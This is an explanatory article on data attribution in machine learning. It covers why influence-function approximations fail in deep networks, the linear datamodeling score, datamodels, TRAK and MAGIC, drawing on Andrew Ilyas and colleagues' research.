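# Andrew Ilyas on influence functions and counterfactual data attribution

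## What data attribution asks, and why the influence-function formula can fail in deep networks

Data attribution is the study of how a machine-learning model's behaviour depends on the examples in its training data. A developer may want to know which photographs led a classifier to mistake a dog for a fish, or how a language model would answer if it had been trained without a certain set of documents. Changing the data and retraining the model is the sure way to find out, but doing this for every question takes far too much computation when the model is large. Researchers therefore estimate the answer. The best-known tool for this is the influence function, an old statistical method that *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought to neural networks.

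Andrew Ilyas finished his doctorate at MIT with the thesis *From Data, to Models, and Back* (2025) and held a Stein Fellowship at Stanford (Stanford Statistics, *A new Stein Fellow for 2024*). He is now a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. He describes his research as an effort to make AI systems more predictable in *Andrew Ilyas*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk.

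Ilyas and various coauthors have argued that if a method claims to predict the effect of changing the training data, researchers should test it against models retrained on changed data. The usual approximations to the influence function often do badly on this test in deep networks. Influence functions are themselves an attempt to predict such effects, so the dispute is over the approximations and how people test them.

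People also want attribution for other purposes. *Data Attribution at Scale*, a 2024 tutorial by Ilyas, Georgiev and colleagues at the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes three, each with its own meaning of a training example's "importance". Corroborative attribution looks for training examples that resemble the case at hand, much as a reader looks for the source behind a statement. Game-theoretic attribution treats the examples as players who jointly earned the model's performance and gives each a fair share of the credit, typically the Shapley value, which is an example's average contribution over all possible orders of adding the data. Predictive attribution forecasts what the model would do after training on different data.

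Similarity search, Shapley values and counterfactual prediction can give different answers about the same training data. Suppose a model knows a fact only because its training data contained two identical copies of a document, and either copy would have been enough. A similarity search finds both copies. The Shapley value gives each copy half the credit. The correct counterfactual prediction is that deleting one copy changes nothing and deleting both removes the fact. Each answer suits its own purpose, but only the prediction is a claim that retraining the model could prove wrong.

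### Training as a function of the data

To make a forecast precise, give each of the $n$ training examples a weight $w_i$ that multiplies its share of the training loss (the measure of error that training tries to make small). A weight of 1 is the ordinary case, 0 removes the example, and 2 counts it twice. A learning algorithm $A$ turns the whole list of weights $w$ into trained parameters $\theta = A(w)$. A measurement $\phi$ then turns the parameters into a single number, such as the model's loss on one test example, which is called the query. Chained together, they give

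$$f(w) = \phi(A(w)).$$

$A$ includes everything about training except the data, such as the architecture and the learning rate. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) define predictive data attribution as an explicit function that approximates $f$ and is fast to compute. The abstract of the ICML tutorial *Data Attribution at Scale* connects predictive data attribution to a classic statistical problem it calls "weighted refitting".

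The simplest change to the data is to drop one example. The leave-one-out effect of example $j$ is the value of $f$ with $w_j = 0$ and every other weight at 1, minus its value with all weights at 1. Finding this effect for every example in a dataset of 50,000 images means training 50,000 more models.

The influence function replaces all that retraining with a slope. It is the derivative of $f$ with respect to each weight, taken at the point where every weight is 1, and it supports a first-order Taylor expansion:

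$$f(w) \approx f(\mathbf{1}) + \sum_{j} (w_j - 1)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_j}.$$

Removing example $j$ lowers its weight by 1, so the predicted effect is minus the slope. For a group of examples, one adds up the individual predictions. So $n$ numbers yield a forecast for every possible subset of the data, which is a remarkable bargain if the forecasts are any good. (They cannot always be. In the case of the duplicated document, each copy has a leave-one-out effect of zero, and two zeros do not add up to the loss of the fact.)

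### The formula for a convex loss

How does one get the slope without retraining? If the training loss is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, there is a closed formula, and the tutorial's chapter on theory derives it in a few lines. Write $\ell_i(\theta)$ for the loss on example $i$. Training finds the bottom of the bowl, and at the bottom the weighted gradients cancel:

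$$\sum_i w_i \nabla \ell_i(\theta) = 0.$$

Now nudge the weight $w_j$. The bottom of the bowl shifts, but the gradients must still cancel at the new bottom, so the derivative of the left-hand side with respect to $w_j$ is zero too. That derivative has a direct part, from the weight itself, and an indirect part, because the parameters move:

$$\nabla \ell_j(\theta) + H\,\frac{d\theta}{dw_j} = 0, \qquad H = \sum_i w_i \nabla^2 \ell_i(\theta).$$

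The matrix $H$ is the Hessian, which holds the second derivatives of the training loss and so describes how sharply the bowl curves in each direction. Solving for the movement of the parameters gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{dw_j} = -H^{-1}\nabla \ell_j(\theta).$$

Removing the example reverses the sign, so the parameters should move by about $H^{-1}\nabla \ell_j$, the inverse Hessian times the example's gradient. Multiplying this movement by the gradient of $\phi$ gives the predicted change in the query. The gradient $\nabla \ell_j$ measures how strongly the example's loss depends on the parameters, and the Hessian measures how sharply the loss on the rest of the data rises as the parameters move. An example has the most effect when its gradient points in a direction where the loss on the other examples rises slowly.

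Averaging the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 is a simple test of the formula. The loss on each number is half its squared distance from a single parameter $\theta$, so the best $\theta$ is the mean, 4. Each number contributes a curvature of 1, so $H = 4$, and the gradient of the loss on 10 is $4 - 10 = -6$. The formula therefore predicts that removing the 10 will change $\theta$ by $-6/4 = -1.5$. The mean of the remaining numbers is 2, so the true change is $-2$, and the formula underestimates its size by a quarter.

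The derivative in this example is correct, and the error comes entirely from extrapolating it too far in a straight line. Removing the 10 also removes its curvature, so the fitted value moves further than the linear estimate predicts. With 100 numbers instead of four, removing one barely changes the total curvature, and the relative error drops to 1%.

For linear regression, dividing the influence-function prediction by $1 - h_j$ makes it exact. Here $h_j$ is the example's leverage, meaning its share of the curvature in the direction it pulls the parameters. In the four-number case $h_j$ is 1/4, and $1.5 / 0.75$ gives exactly 2. The uncorrected prediction is less accurate when leverage is high. In ordinary linear regression, average leverage is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, so the prediction can still be inaccurate with a large dataset if the model is also large.

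Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) observed this in logistic regression, a convex model, in *Rescaled Influence Functions*. One of their tasks was to distinguish dogs from fish using 1,800 images and 2,048 parameters. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training set and refitted the model. Across their datasets, the standard formula typically underestimated the resulting change. Dividing each example's estimate by its $1 - h_j$ brought the predictions close to the actual change, with almost no extra computation. The standard formula was similarly accurate only under strong regularisation, a penalty on large parameters that adds curvature which doesn't change when examples are removed.

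### Four assumptions that deep networks break

In a deep network, the straight-line approximation still introduces error, but a more basic problem is that the formula may no longer give the slope at all. The tutorial's chapter on deep learning lists four features of neural networks that complicate the classical method: non-convexity, randomness, training that stops before convergence, and size. They affect different steps of the derivation.

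Non-convexity causes problems in the last step, inverting $H$. A neural network's loss surface has many valleys, ridges and long flat stretches. Along a perfectly flat direction the curvature is zero, so $H$ has no inverse. Along a ridge the curvature is negative, and the formula moves the parameters in the wrong direction. Even at the bottom of a well-shaped valley, the formula only describes how that valley shifts, while a retrained network may settle in a different one. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic, Ilyas and colleagues (2026) still name non-convexity as the reason that methods that use little compute struggle to predict the effects of removing data. Flat directions also occur outside deep learning, for example in a linear regression with more parameters than examples. Rubinstein (2026) points out in the abstract of a talk, *Data Attribution in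 High Dimensions and without Strong Convexity*, that the existing theory needs a strong form of convexity that rarely holds, even for simple linear problems.

Randomness in training violates an assumption made before the derivation begins, that the weights on the training examples determine the model. A network starts from random parameters and sees its data in random order, so two runs on the same data end with different parameters, and $A(w)$ is no longer a deterministic function that can be differentiated. The leave-one-out effect also becomes random. Suppose the query's loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing one example shifts its average by 0.001. Estimating that shift with a standard error of half its size would take about 80,000 runs with the example and as many without. To avoid this problem, one can either predict only the average over many runs or,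 as Ilyas and Engstrom later proposed, fix every source of randomness and ask about one particular run.

The formula can also fail when training stops early, because its derivation assumes that the gradients sum to zero. Developers rarely train a network that far, so the gradients have a nonzero sum that depends on the weights, and the formula leaves it out. In the four-number example, two steps of gradient descent from $\theta = 0$ with a step size of 0.1 bring $\theta$ to 2.56. Without the 10, they bring it to 1.02, so removing the 10 actually changes $\theta$ by $-1.54$. The formula, applied at 2.56, predicts a change of $-7.44/4 = -1.86$. This is too large, whereas the formula's prediction was too small when training had converged. Differentiating the two steps themselves gives $-1.44$, which is much closer, and Ilyas and Engstrom's method differentiates through a full training run in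 the same way.

Network size is mostly a practical problem, since the algebra remains valid but becomes infeasible to carry out. A network with 10 million parameters, small by present standards, has a Hessian with $10^{14}$ entries, which takes about 400 terabytes to store at four bytes each, and the time needed to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its width. Practitioners therefore replace the Hessian with a more manageable approximation. Many use the Gauss–Newton matrix, which is the Hessian of a linearised version of the network, and then simplify it further, for instance by treating the layers as independent.

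*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, 2025) tested whether the quality of these substitutes matters when so many other assumptions have already failed. In a controlled classification setting, closer approximations to the Hessian consistently gave better attributions. At least part of the error in practice therefore comes from crude curvature estimates, and better numerical work can reduce it. But a more accurate final Hessian can't correct for training that stopped before reaching a minimum, or determine which of several minima retraining would reach.

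### Damping, and the question it answers

The standard remedy for a Hessian that can't be safely inverted is damping, which adds a small positive number $\lambda$ to its diagonal and so to the curvature in every direction. Suppose an example's gradient is 0.2 in each of two directions, the first with curvature 2 and the second nearly flat, with curvature 0.01. Without damping, the formula moves the parameters by $0.2/2 = 0.1$ in the first direction and by $0.2/0.01 = 20$ in the second. A move of 20 is hard to believe, because the formula relies on a quadratic approximation of the loss that holds only near the trained parameters. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the moves become $0.2/2.1$, about 0.095, and $0.2/0.11$, about 1.8. Damping therefore cuts the move in the nearly flat direction by about nine-tenths while barely changing the other.

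A small $\lambda$ does not by itself fix negative curvature. If a direction had curvature $-0.05$, damping of 0.1 would make the total positive, but damping of 0.051 would leave a total of only 0.001 and a response of 200. This is one reason to use the Gauss–Newton matrix, whose curvature is never negative. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that this matrix is invertible with any positive damping, even when the network has not finished training. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes the damped matrix, evaluated at the parameters where training ended, as the typical choice for neural networks.

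Damping stabilizes the formula but changes what it estimates. The undamped formula estimates where the minimum of the loss would move if the example were removed. The damped formula adds a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for moving the parameters away from their current values, which retraining from scratch does not impose. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reaches the same interpretation by a different route, in which the damping coefficient sets how strongly the analysis is confined to the neighbourhood of the trained model.

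Damping shrinks some estimates more than others, so it can change which examples look important. Suppose one example has a gradient of size 0.2 in the flat direction, another has a gradient of size 3 in the stiff direction, and the query is equally sensitive to both directions. Without damping, the first example's estimated influence is 20 and the second's is 1.5. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the first is still larger, at 1.8 compared with 1.4, but at $\lambda = 0.2$ it is smaller, at 0.95 compared with 1.36. The derivation doesn't determine which of these values to use.

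Damping still has some justification, because a finite training run can move only so far along a flat direction. In a purely quadratic model, gradient descent whose step size times number of steps comes to 10 would respond to the example with the 0.2 gradients by about 0.1 in the stiff direction and 1.9 in the flat one. The flat response is close to the damped answer and far from the undamped answer of 20. Damping can therefore roughly approximate training that stopped early, provided that $\lambda$ suits the length of the run. It can't account for a jump to another valley, and Ilyas and his coauthors doubt in their tutorial that such after-the-fact fixes are the right approach. They also cite a 2022 paper by Juhan Bae and colleagues, who concluded that influence estimates in deep networks approximate a quantity they named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), rather than the leave-one-out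 effect. How closely these estimates match the results of retraining has to be measured. For this, Ilyas and his coauthors favour the linear datamodeling score, which compares predictions with the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data.

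## Tests that retrain on random subsets of the data

Statisticians of the 1970s and 1980s used influence functions to find the data points that most affected a fitted model. Their models were small. One early paper, by Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg, used 24 data points and 10 parameters. In 2017 Koh and Liang made the calculation feasible for much larger models by computing products of the Hessian with vectors, without building the Hessian itself. Each product takes about as much computation as a gradient, and they repeat this step until they have a good approximation to the inverse Hessian times the query's gradient. They compute that vector once per query, then take its dot product with each training example's gradient to estimate the example's influence.

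They also checked their estimates by retraining. For a logistic regression trained on 55,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, they took the 500 images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified digit and retrained without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. A small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters was harder because its training had not converged and its Hessian needed damping. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86 over the 100 most influential images. They also tried a support vector machine, whose loss has a kink where the second derivative doesn't exist. The formula greatly overestimated the effects until they smoothed the kink, which brought the correlation to 0.95.

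The network result was encouraging, but it came from a tiny network and from the training images with the largest estimates. Koh and Liang also retrained by running 30,000 more steps from the trained weights, which gives a network little chance to reach a different local minimum.

### Deeper networks and a failed sanity check

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated the comparison on larger networks. For the MNIST test image with the highest loss, the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects fell from 0.87 in the small network to 0.26 in an 18-layer ResNet (a standard type of image classifier) and 0.22 in a 50-layer one. In a very small network trained on the Iris flower dataset, widening the layers from 8 to 50 units also lowered the correlation, from 0.82 to 0.56. Basu and colleagues could compute the exact Hessian for networks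 of that size, so crude approximations of it can't explain all of the decline.

Weight decay, a form of regularisation, usually helped, but on the CIFAR-10 image dataset three of the five networks did better without it. Each correlation for the larger networks comes from one test image and 40 training images, so a gap like 0.26 versus 0.22 is not meaningful, but the fall from 0.87 is too large to be chance. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, still considered the cause of the fragility unclear.

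On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15, but the retraining results were unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the original model for two more epochs on all the data, the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.679. A change that large would hide the effect of removing one training image. They suggested measuring the effect of removing groups of examples instead.

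In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) tested standard influence estimators on a case that should have been easy. They trained networks to tell frogs from airplanes on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, plus 150 handwritten zeros from MNIST labelled "airplane". Networks trained without the zeros classified new zeros almost at random, while networks trained with them always classified new zeros as airplanes, so the 150 zeros caused that classification. Across 30 networks, however, none of the estimators consistently placed zeros among the five most influential training images for a new zero, and influence functions ranked frogs highest.

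This happened because the networks learned the zeros so well that the loss on them, and therefore the gradient, shrank to almost nothing, which made any estimate proportional to the gradient tiny too. Dividing each gradient by its length fixed the ranking. The leave-one-out effect of a single zero may really be close to nothing, since the other 149 provide the same information. But adding up 150 such small estimates badly underpredicts the effect of removing all the zeros together.

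### Why resemblance can't settle the matter

Many papers support an attribution method by showing a query beside its most "influential" training images, which often resemble it. *Scaling to deep learning*, the chapter on neural networks in the ICML tutorial by Ilyas and his coauthors, rejects this as a test of predictive attribution. People want to trace a model's behaviour to its data because models often behave strangely. Judging a method by whether its matches look sensible to a person will favour methods that return such matches over one that correctly reports a strange dependence.

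Koh and Liang had already found such dependences in a classifier that separated dogs from fish. Some of the training images that most helped it recognise a certain fish showed dogs that looked nothing like that fish. The classifier was a logistic regression on top of a frozen network, a setting where the influence formula is fairly reliable.

The alternative is to make a forecast with each method and then retrain to check it. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023), which Ilyas co-wrote, turned this into a standard procedure called the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

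### Computing the score

For one query, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Draw $m$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training set, each usually containing half of it.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on the query, $f(S_k)$. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets and trained five models on each, averaging the five outputs to reduce the noise from random initialisation and data order.
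3. Ask the attribution method for a score $\tau_i$ for each training example, and predict the output for a subset by adding up the scores of the examples in it: $g(S_k) = \sum_{i \in S_k} \tau_i$.
4. Rank the subsets by actual output and again by predicted output, and compute the Spearman correlation between the rankings.

The method's LDS is the average over many queries (2,000 in the TRAK experiments). For an influence function, step 3 gives the linear prediction from the Taylor expansion, minus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

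Suppose there are five subsets whose true outputs rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and a method ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The rank differences are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1 in size, so their squares sum to 4, and

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.8.$$

A score of 1 means a perfect ordering, and a method that guesses will average 0.

On a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, the influence-function estimates of Park and colleagues scored 0.037. If outputs and predictions are roughly normally distributed, a method with that score correctly picks which of two random subsets gives the higher output about 51% of the time. But they used gradients from only the network's last layer, because including more layers made the inversion algorithm diverge or run out of memory. The score is therefore for a common, heavily truncated approximation, and the influence function itself might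 do better.

### Datamodels

A low score could also have a less interesting cause. Training a deep network is complicated, and perhaps no sum of per-example scores could predict its result. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, had already tested this by brute force. They treated prediction as a regression problem in which each data point is an entire training run. The inputs are 50,000 zeros and ones recording which training images the run included, and the target is the trained network's margin on one test image, meaning its raw score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. They then fitted a linear function by minimising

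$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Big(\tau_0 + \sum_{i \in S_k}\tau_i - f(S_k)\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |\tau_i|.$$

The last term pushes most of the weights to zero, on the assumption that a given prediction depends on relatively few training images.

Ilyas and his coauthors trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the CIFAR-10 training data, at 17 seconds each on one GPU, and more than two million others on subsets of other sizes. They could use the same networks for every test image, because each network gives a margin for all of them. For subsets left out of the regression, the predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with margins averaged over 100 retrained networks.

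That number is not comparable with an LDS. It pools thousands of test images, some easy and some hard whatever the training subset, so a datamodel can raise its score by predicting which are which. The LDS holds the query fixed and measures only how well a method predicts differences between subsets. Ilyas and colleagues did find that a strong linear relationship persists for individual images. After hundreds of steps of non-convex training, the network's output, averaged over random seeds, is close to a linear function of which examples were present. The linear form therefore can't be the main reason that influence estimates fail on such networks. Ilyas talked about this line of work in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Adversarial Examples and Data Modelling*, an August 2024 interview from the end of his doctoral studies.

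An influence function estimates a slope, which describes a small change to the full dataset, while a datamodel weight is close to the average effect of adding an example to a random half of the dataset. In the earlier case of a fact stated in two identical documents, each copy has a leave-one-out effect of zero. But a random half of the data lacks the other copy about half the time, so each copy gets a datamodel weight of about 0.5. The datamodel then correctly predicts that deleting both copies removes the fact, but wrongly predicts that deleting one removes half of it.

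### TRAK

Few people can train 300,000 networks to explain one, so TRAK is designed to reach similar accuracy by training only a handful. It replaces the network with a simpler model for which the influence formula works well.

It first linearises the network around its trained parameters, which turns it into a logistic regression whose input features are the network's own gradients. There are as many features as parameters, perhaps millions, so it multiplies each gradient by a random matrix that shrinks it to a few thousand numbers while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients. If $\phi(z)$ is the shrunken gradient for the query and the rows of $\Phi$ are those for the training examples, the score of example $i$ is

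$$\tau_i = \phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to example $i$'s correct label. This is the influence function of the logistic regression with some terms dropped, including the leverage correction, which made little difference in practice. TRAK then averages over several networks, each trained on a different random subset, and sets the smallest scores to zero.

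Park and colleagues point out that the TRAK formula can also be derived as an influence function with a Gauss–Newton matrix in place of the Hessian. TRAK therefore approximates influence functions too, so its results are evidence against the older approximations but not against influence functions themselves.

The table gives each method's LDS, the number of trained models it used, and its running time on one GPU. QNLI is a language task on which the researchers fine-tuned BERT, a text model.

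| Task | TRAK | Datamodels | Influence functions (last layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.271 (20 models, 20 min) | 0.199 (5,000 models, 2,500 min) | 0.037 (1 model, 20,000 min) |
| QNLI | 0.416 (10 models, 640 min) | 0.344 (20,000 models, 176,000 min) | 0.114 (1 model, 18,000 min) |
| ImageNet | 0.188 (100 models, 2,920 min) | 0.145 (30,000 models, 525,000 min) | 0.037 (20 models, over 100,000 min) |

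At these budgets, datamodels took over a hundred times as long as TRAK and scored lower, though they can overtake it with still more training runs. The comparison somewhat favoured TRAK, because its developers chose the cutoff for small scores by maximising the LDS and computed its scores from networks trained on random halves of the data, the same kind of subset that the LDS uses. TRAK remained predictive, with some loss of accuracy, when they tested it on networks trained on three-quarters of the data.

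The forecasts are still weak in absolute terms. By the same rough conversion as before, a correlation of 0.271 corresponds to picking the higher of two subsets about 59% of the time. TRAK's scores for individual training images have a correlation of only 0.26 with the datamodel weights, compared with 0.03 for last-layer influence functions.

The tutorial chapter extends the comparison to GPT-2, a language model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Across ResNet-9, BERT and GPT-2, the original influence-function method predicted poorly however much computation it used, as did similarity between the network's internal representations. Datamodels did best when given enough training runs. Among the methods that need less computation, TRAK did best on images and EK-FAC on language modelling. EK-FAC is an influence-function approximation that estimates curvature more carefully, and Anthropic used it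 in its 2023 study. The tutorial suggests that the two methods' simplifying assumptions suit different architectures, which is plausible but not tested there. EK-FAC's result also counts against any blanket claim that influence functions fail in deep networks.

### What the score leaves out

The LDS is now commonly used. *dattri* (2024), a software library for data attribution, includes it as one of three standard metrics, alongside leave-one-out correlation and detecting mislabelled examples. The LDS has several weaknesses as a measure of predictive attribution.

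The obvious drawback of these tests is the amount of compute they need. A hundred subsets with five models each means 500 training runs, which takes a couple of hours for a fast CIFAR-10 network and is infeasible for pretraining a large language model. Researchers can, however, reuse the runs to score any number of methods. *DATE-LM* (2025) instead scores attribution methods for language models by how well they serve practical applications.

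Because the LDS uses only ranks, it also ignores scale. A method that predicts changes of 10, 20 and 30 where the true changes are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gets a perfect score. Such a method is no help to a developer who needs to know whether deleting some data will change a model noticeably. The LDS also doesn't reflect one effect of damping, since shrinking every prediction by the same factor leaves the score unchanged.

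The score as Park and colleagues define it assumes that effects add up, so it can't reward a method for modeling two documents as substitutes. The tutorial defines predictive attribution more broadly, allowing any function of the subset, and lists non-linear methods among the open problems.

The most serious limitation, I think many practitioners would find, is the use of random subsets.

Users usually want to remove chosen examples, such as every document on a topic or from one publisher. If a dataset contains 100 near-identical images, a random half will almost always include between 35 and 65 of them, so the LDS hardly ever tests what happens when all 100 are removed. Random halves are also far from the full dataset. An influence function could have exactly the right slope at full weight and still score badly because its linear approximation is inaccurate that far away.

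In some direct tests, datamodels predicted the effects of removing chosen training images well. Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 CIFAR-10 images, picked for their apparent importance to a query, and the datamodels' predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the results of retraining. The correlation was 0.90 on a dataset of satellite images. For a fifth of the CIFAR-10 test images they examined, the datamodels predicted that deleting fewer than 40 chosen training images would cause a misclassification, whereas the best rival method needed more than 600. Datamodels fitted on subsets of different sizes were better at predicting different kinds of removal, so the best subset size depends on the use.

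According to the tutorial, a low LDS doesn't make a method useless, because the score measures only how well the method predicts the results of retraining. Hammoudeh and Lowd found that deleting the training images that influence functions ranked highest raised the error on a query much more than random deletion did, so a method that predicts retraining poorly can still find examples that matter. In a spam dataset with 10% of its labels flipped, Koh and Liang found the flipped labels faster by using influence estimates to choose which emails to check than by checking the emails with the highest loss.

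A method that predicts the effects of removing training data well can also be poor at finding the texts that state a given fact. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on short texts and used each method to search for such texts. BM25, an ordinary keyword search, scored 0.77 on a standard retrieval measure, and TRAK scored 0.42. They then deleted each method's choices and retrained the model. Its accuracy on the facts fell by 10% after deleting BM25's choices and by 34% after deleting TRAK's. Deleting the texts labeled in the dataset as stating the facts lowered accuracy by only 12%, perhaps because the model had pieced the answers together from other texts.

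## The exact influence function, tested on a single training run

An attribution method has only the data to go on, so it can't forecast the random differences between training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom express this as a split in the prediction error. If $\hat f(w)$ is the forecast for data weights $w$, then averaging over random seeds gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(w) - f(w))^2\big] = \underbrace{\big(\hat f(w) - \mathbb{E}[f(w)]\big)^2}_{\text{reducible}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(w) - \mathbb{E}[f(w)])^2\big]}_{\text{irreducible}}.$$

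A better method can shrink the reducible error but not the irreducible error, which is the variance between seeds and doesn't involve $\hat f$. In the earlier example of a noisy query, even a perfect forecast of the average would typically miss an individual run by about a hundred times the effect of removing one training example.

Ilyas and Engstrom respond with single-model attribution, which fixes the initial parameters, the data order and every other source of randomness, so that each $w$ leads to exactly one trained model and the irreducible error is zero. They ask what this particular model would have done without certain examples, rather than the usual question of what a newly trained model would do on average. A developer often wants to know this about a model that has misbehaved. It is also harder to predict, because averaging perfect predictions for individual runs over seeds would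 answer the usual question, but a perfect prediction of the average doesn't determine what any one run would do.

### Differentiating through the training run

Once the randomness is fixed, $f$ is an ordinary function, and its slope at full weight is the influence function. Getting that slope doesn't require a convex loss, a converged network or an inverse Hessian, because one can differentiate the training procedure itself. The result is a metagradient, a gradient taken through the whole of training with respect to a choice made beforehand, in this case the data weights. The method, which shares the name MAGIC with the paper, treats training as a chain of updates:

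$$s_{t+1} = h_t\big(s_t,\, g_t\big), \qquad g_t = \sum_{i \in B_t} w_i \nabla \ell_i(s_t).$$

The state $s_t$ contains the parameters and anything else the optimiser carries from step to step, such as Adam's running averages of past gradients. The batch $B_t$ contains the examples used at step $t$. An example's weight affects the final model through every step whose batch contains that example, and the chain rule adds up these effects.

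1. Train the model for $T$ steps and compute $\Delta_T$, the gradient of the query's measurement with respect to the final state.
2. Go back one step. Multiply $\Delta_{t+1}$ by the derivative of that step's update with respect to the data weights, which gives the step's contribution to the metagradient.
3. Multiply $\Delta_{t+1}$ by the derivative of the same update with respect to the state before it. This gives $\Delta_t$, the query's sensitivity to a small change in the state at step $t$.
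4. Repeat until the start of training, and add up the contributions.

The earlier example with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 can be worked by hand. Two gradient steps of size 0.1 take $\theta$ from 0 to 1.6 and then to 2.56. The measurement is $\theta$ itself, so $\Delta_2 = 1$. In the second step, the number 10 raised $\theta$ by $0.1 \times (10 - 1.6) = 0.84$. That step also multiplied any existing change in $\theta$ by $1 - 0.1 \times 4 = 0.6$, so $\Delta_1 = 0.6$. In the first step, the 10 raised $\theta$ by 1, of which 0.6 remained after the second step. The total is $0.84 + 0.6 = 1.44$, which gives the earlier prediction of $-1.44$.

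The backward pass needs the state at every step in reverse order, but a large model has far too many states to store. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, avoid storing them all with an algorithm called REPLAY. It saves a few widely spaced states and recreates the others by training again from the nearest saved one, which works because the training is deterministic. It divides the run into $k$ segments, divides the last segment into $k$ again, and continues until a segment fits in memory. After processing that segment, it discards the states and moves to the segment before. For a run of 1,000 steps with $k = 10$, REPLAY holds roughly 30 states at a time and carries out about four runs' worth of training steps.

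In practice, each MAGIC query takes three to five times as long as training the model. On CIFAR-10 that is 15 minutes on one A100 GPU, and Ilyas and Engstrom found TRAK and EK-FAC 20 to 100 times slower for a single query. But TRAK and EK-FAC take hardly any longer when there are more queries, while MAGIC must start again for each one. MAGIC would need about 500 GPU-hours for the 2,000 queries in the TRAK experiments.

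### Training that responds smoothly

An exact slope is useful only if the function is roughly straight nearby. If raising an example's weight by $\varepsilon$ changes the query by $\Delta(\varepsilon)$, then in a smooth training procedure, raising it by $2\varepsilon$ changes the query by about $2\Delta(\varepsilon)$. If the procedure isn't smooth, the change may vary erratically with $\varepsilon$, and no method that adds up per-example scores can predict it.

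Many standard training procedures fail this condition. Engstrom and colleagues found that the metagradients of these procedures were often infinite. To find better procedures, they train a network three times, once on the original data, once on data shifted by a small amount, and once on data shifted by twice that amount, and check whether the parameters move in the same direction with each shift. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, smoothness improved when they widened the network, scaled down its final outputs and placed the normalisation layers before the activation functions instead of after them. The smoothest versions were still nearly as accurate as the best ones. Ilyas and Engstrom also mention a simpler remedy: train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, though the attribution then can't cover the data from those early steps.

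### Results with 1% of the data removed

Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with the same seed, and computed the LDS. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, while the earlier methods reached only 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions were also accurate in absolute terms, which the LDS doesn't measure. TRAK's and EK-FAC's predictions were so far from the right order of magnitude that Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to draw them on the same plot.

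This changes the case against influence functions. MAGIC uses the same first-order Taylor expansion as Koh and Liang, and differs only in how it computes the slope. In these settings, then, a linear approximation is good enough to predict the effect of removing small random sets of training examples from a deep network's training data, and earlier methods failed because they approximated the slope. Engstrom and colleagues provide some independent evidence that metagradients capture real effects of the data. They used metagradients to alter a small fraction of the CIFAR-10 training images to make the resulting classifier as inaccurate as possible. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, whereas the best previous attack had lowered it only to 91%.

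The 0.96 isn't comparable with TRAK's 0.271 in the earlier subset tests. Those tests made a much larger change, removing half of the data, and averaged five runs per subset instead of fixing the seed. Fixing the seed may also have put the older methods at a disadvantage in this test. If removing the same examples pushes different runs in different directions, a method that perfectly predicted the average effect could still score badly on one run. The test doesn't show how much of the gap between the methods comes from this.

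MAGIC's accuracy falls as more data is removed, because its prediction is linear and the true response curves away from it. Ilyas and Engstrom saw this decline in tests that removed up to 20% of the data. In a later experiment by Chen and colleagues, also with a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the exact influence function scored 0.91 with 1% removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on short children's stories, the score stayed above 0.99 at both levels. Fine-tuning may be an easier setting, since it starts from a trained model and usually changes it less.

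### Many queries at once

Chen and colleagues, who include Ilyas, tried to reduce the computation needed for large numbers of queries. Because differentiation is linear, a backward pass that starts from a weighted mix of several queries' gradients returns the same mix of their attribution scores. A developer who only wants to explain the average loss on 500 queries therefore needs just one pass. To separate the individual queries, they run a limited number of passes on chosen mixes and estimate each query's scores as the closest combination of the results. Finding these combinations requires an additional forward pass through training for each backward pass.

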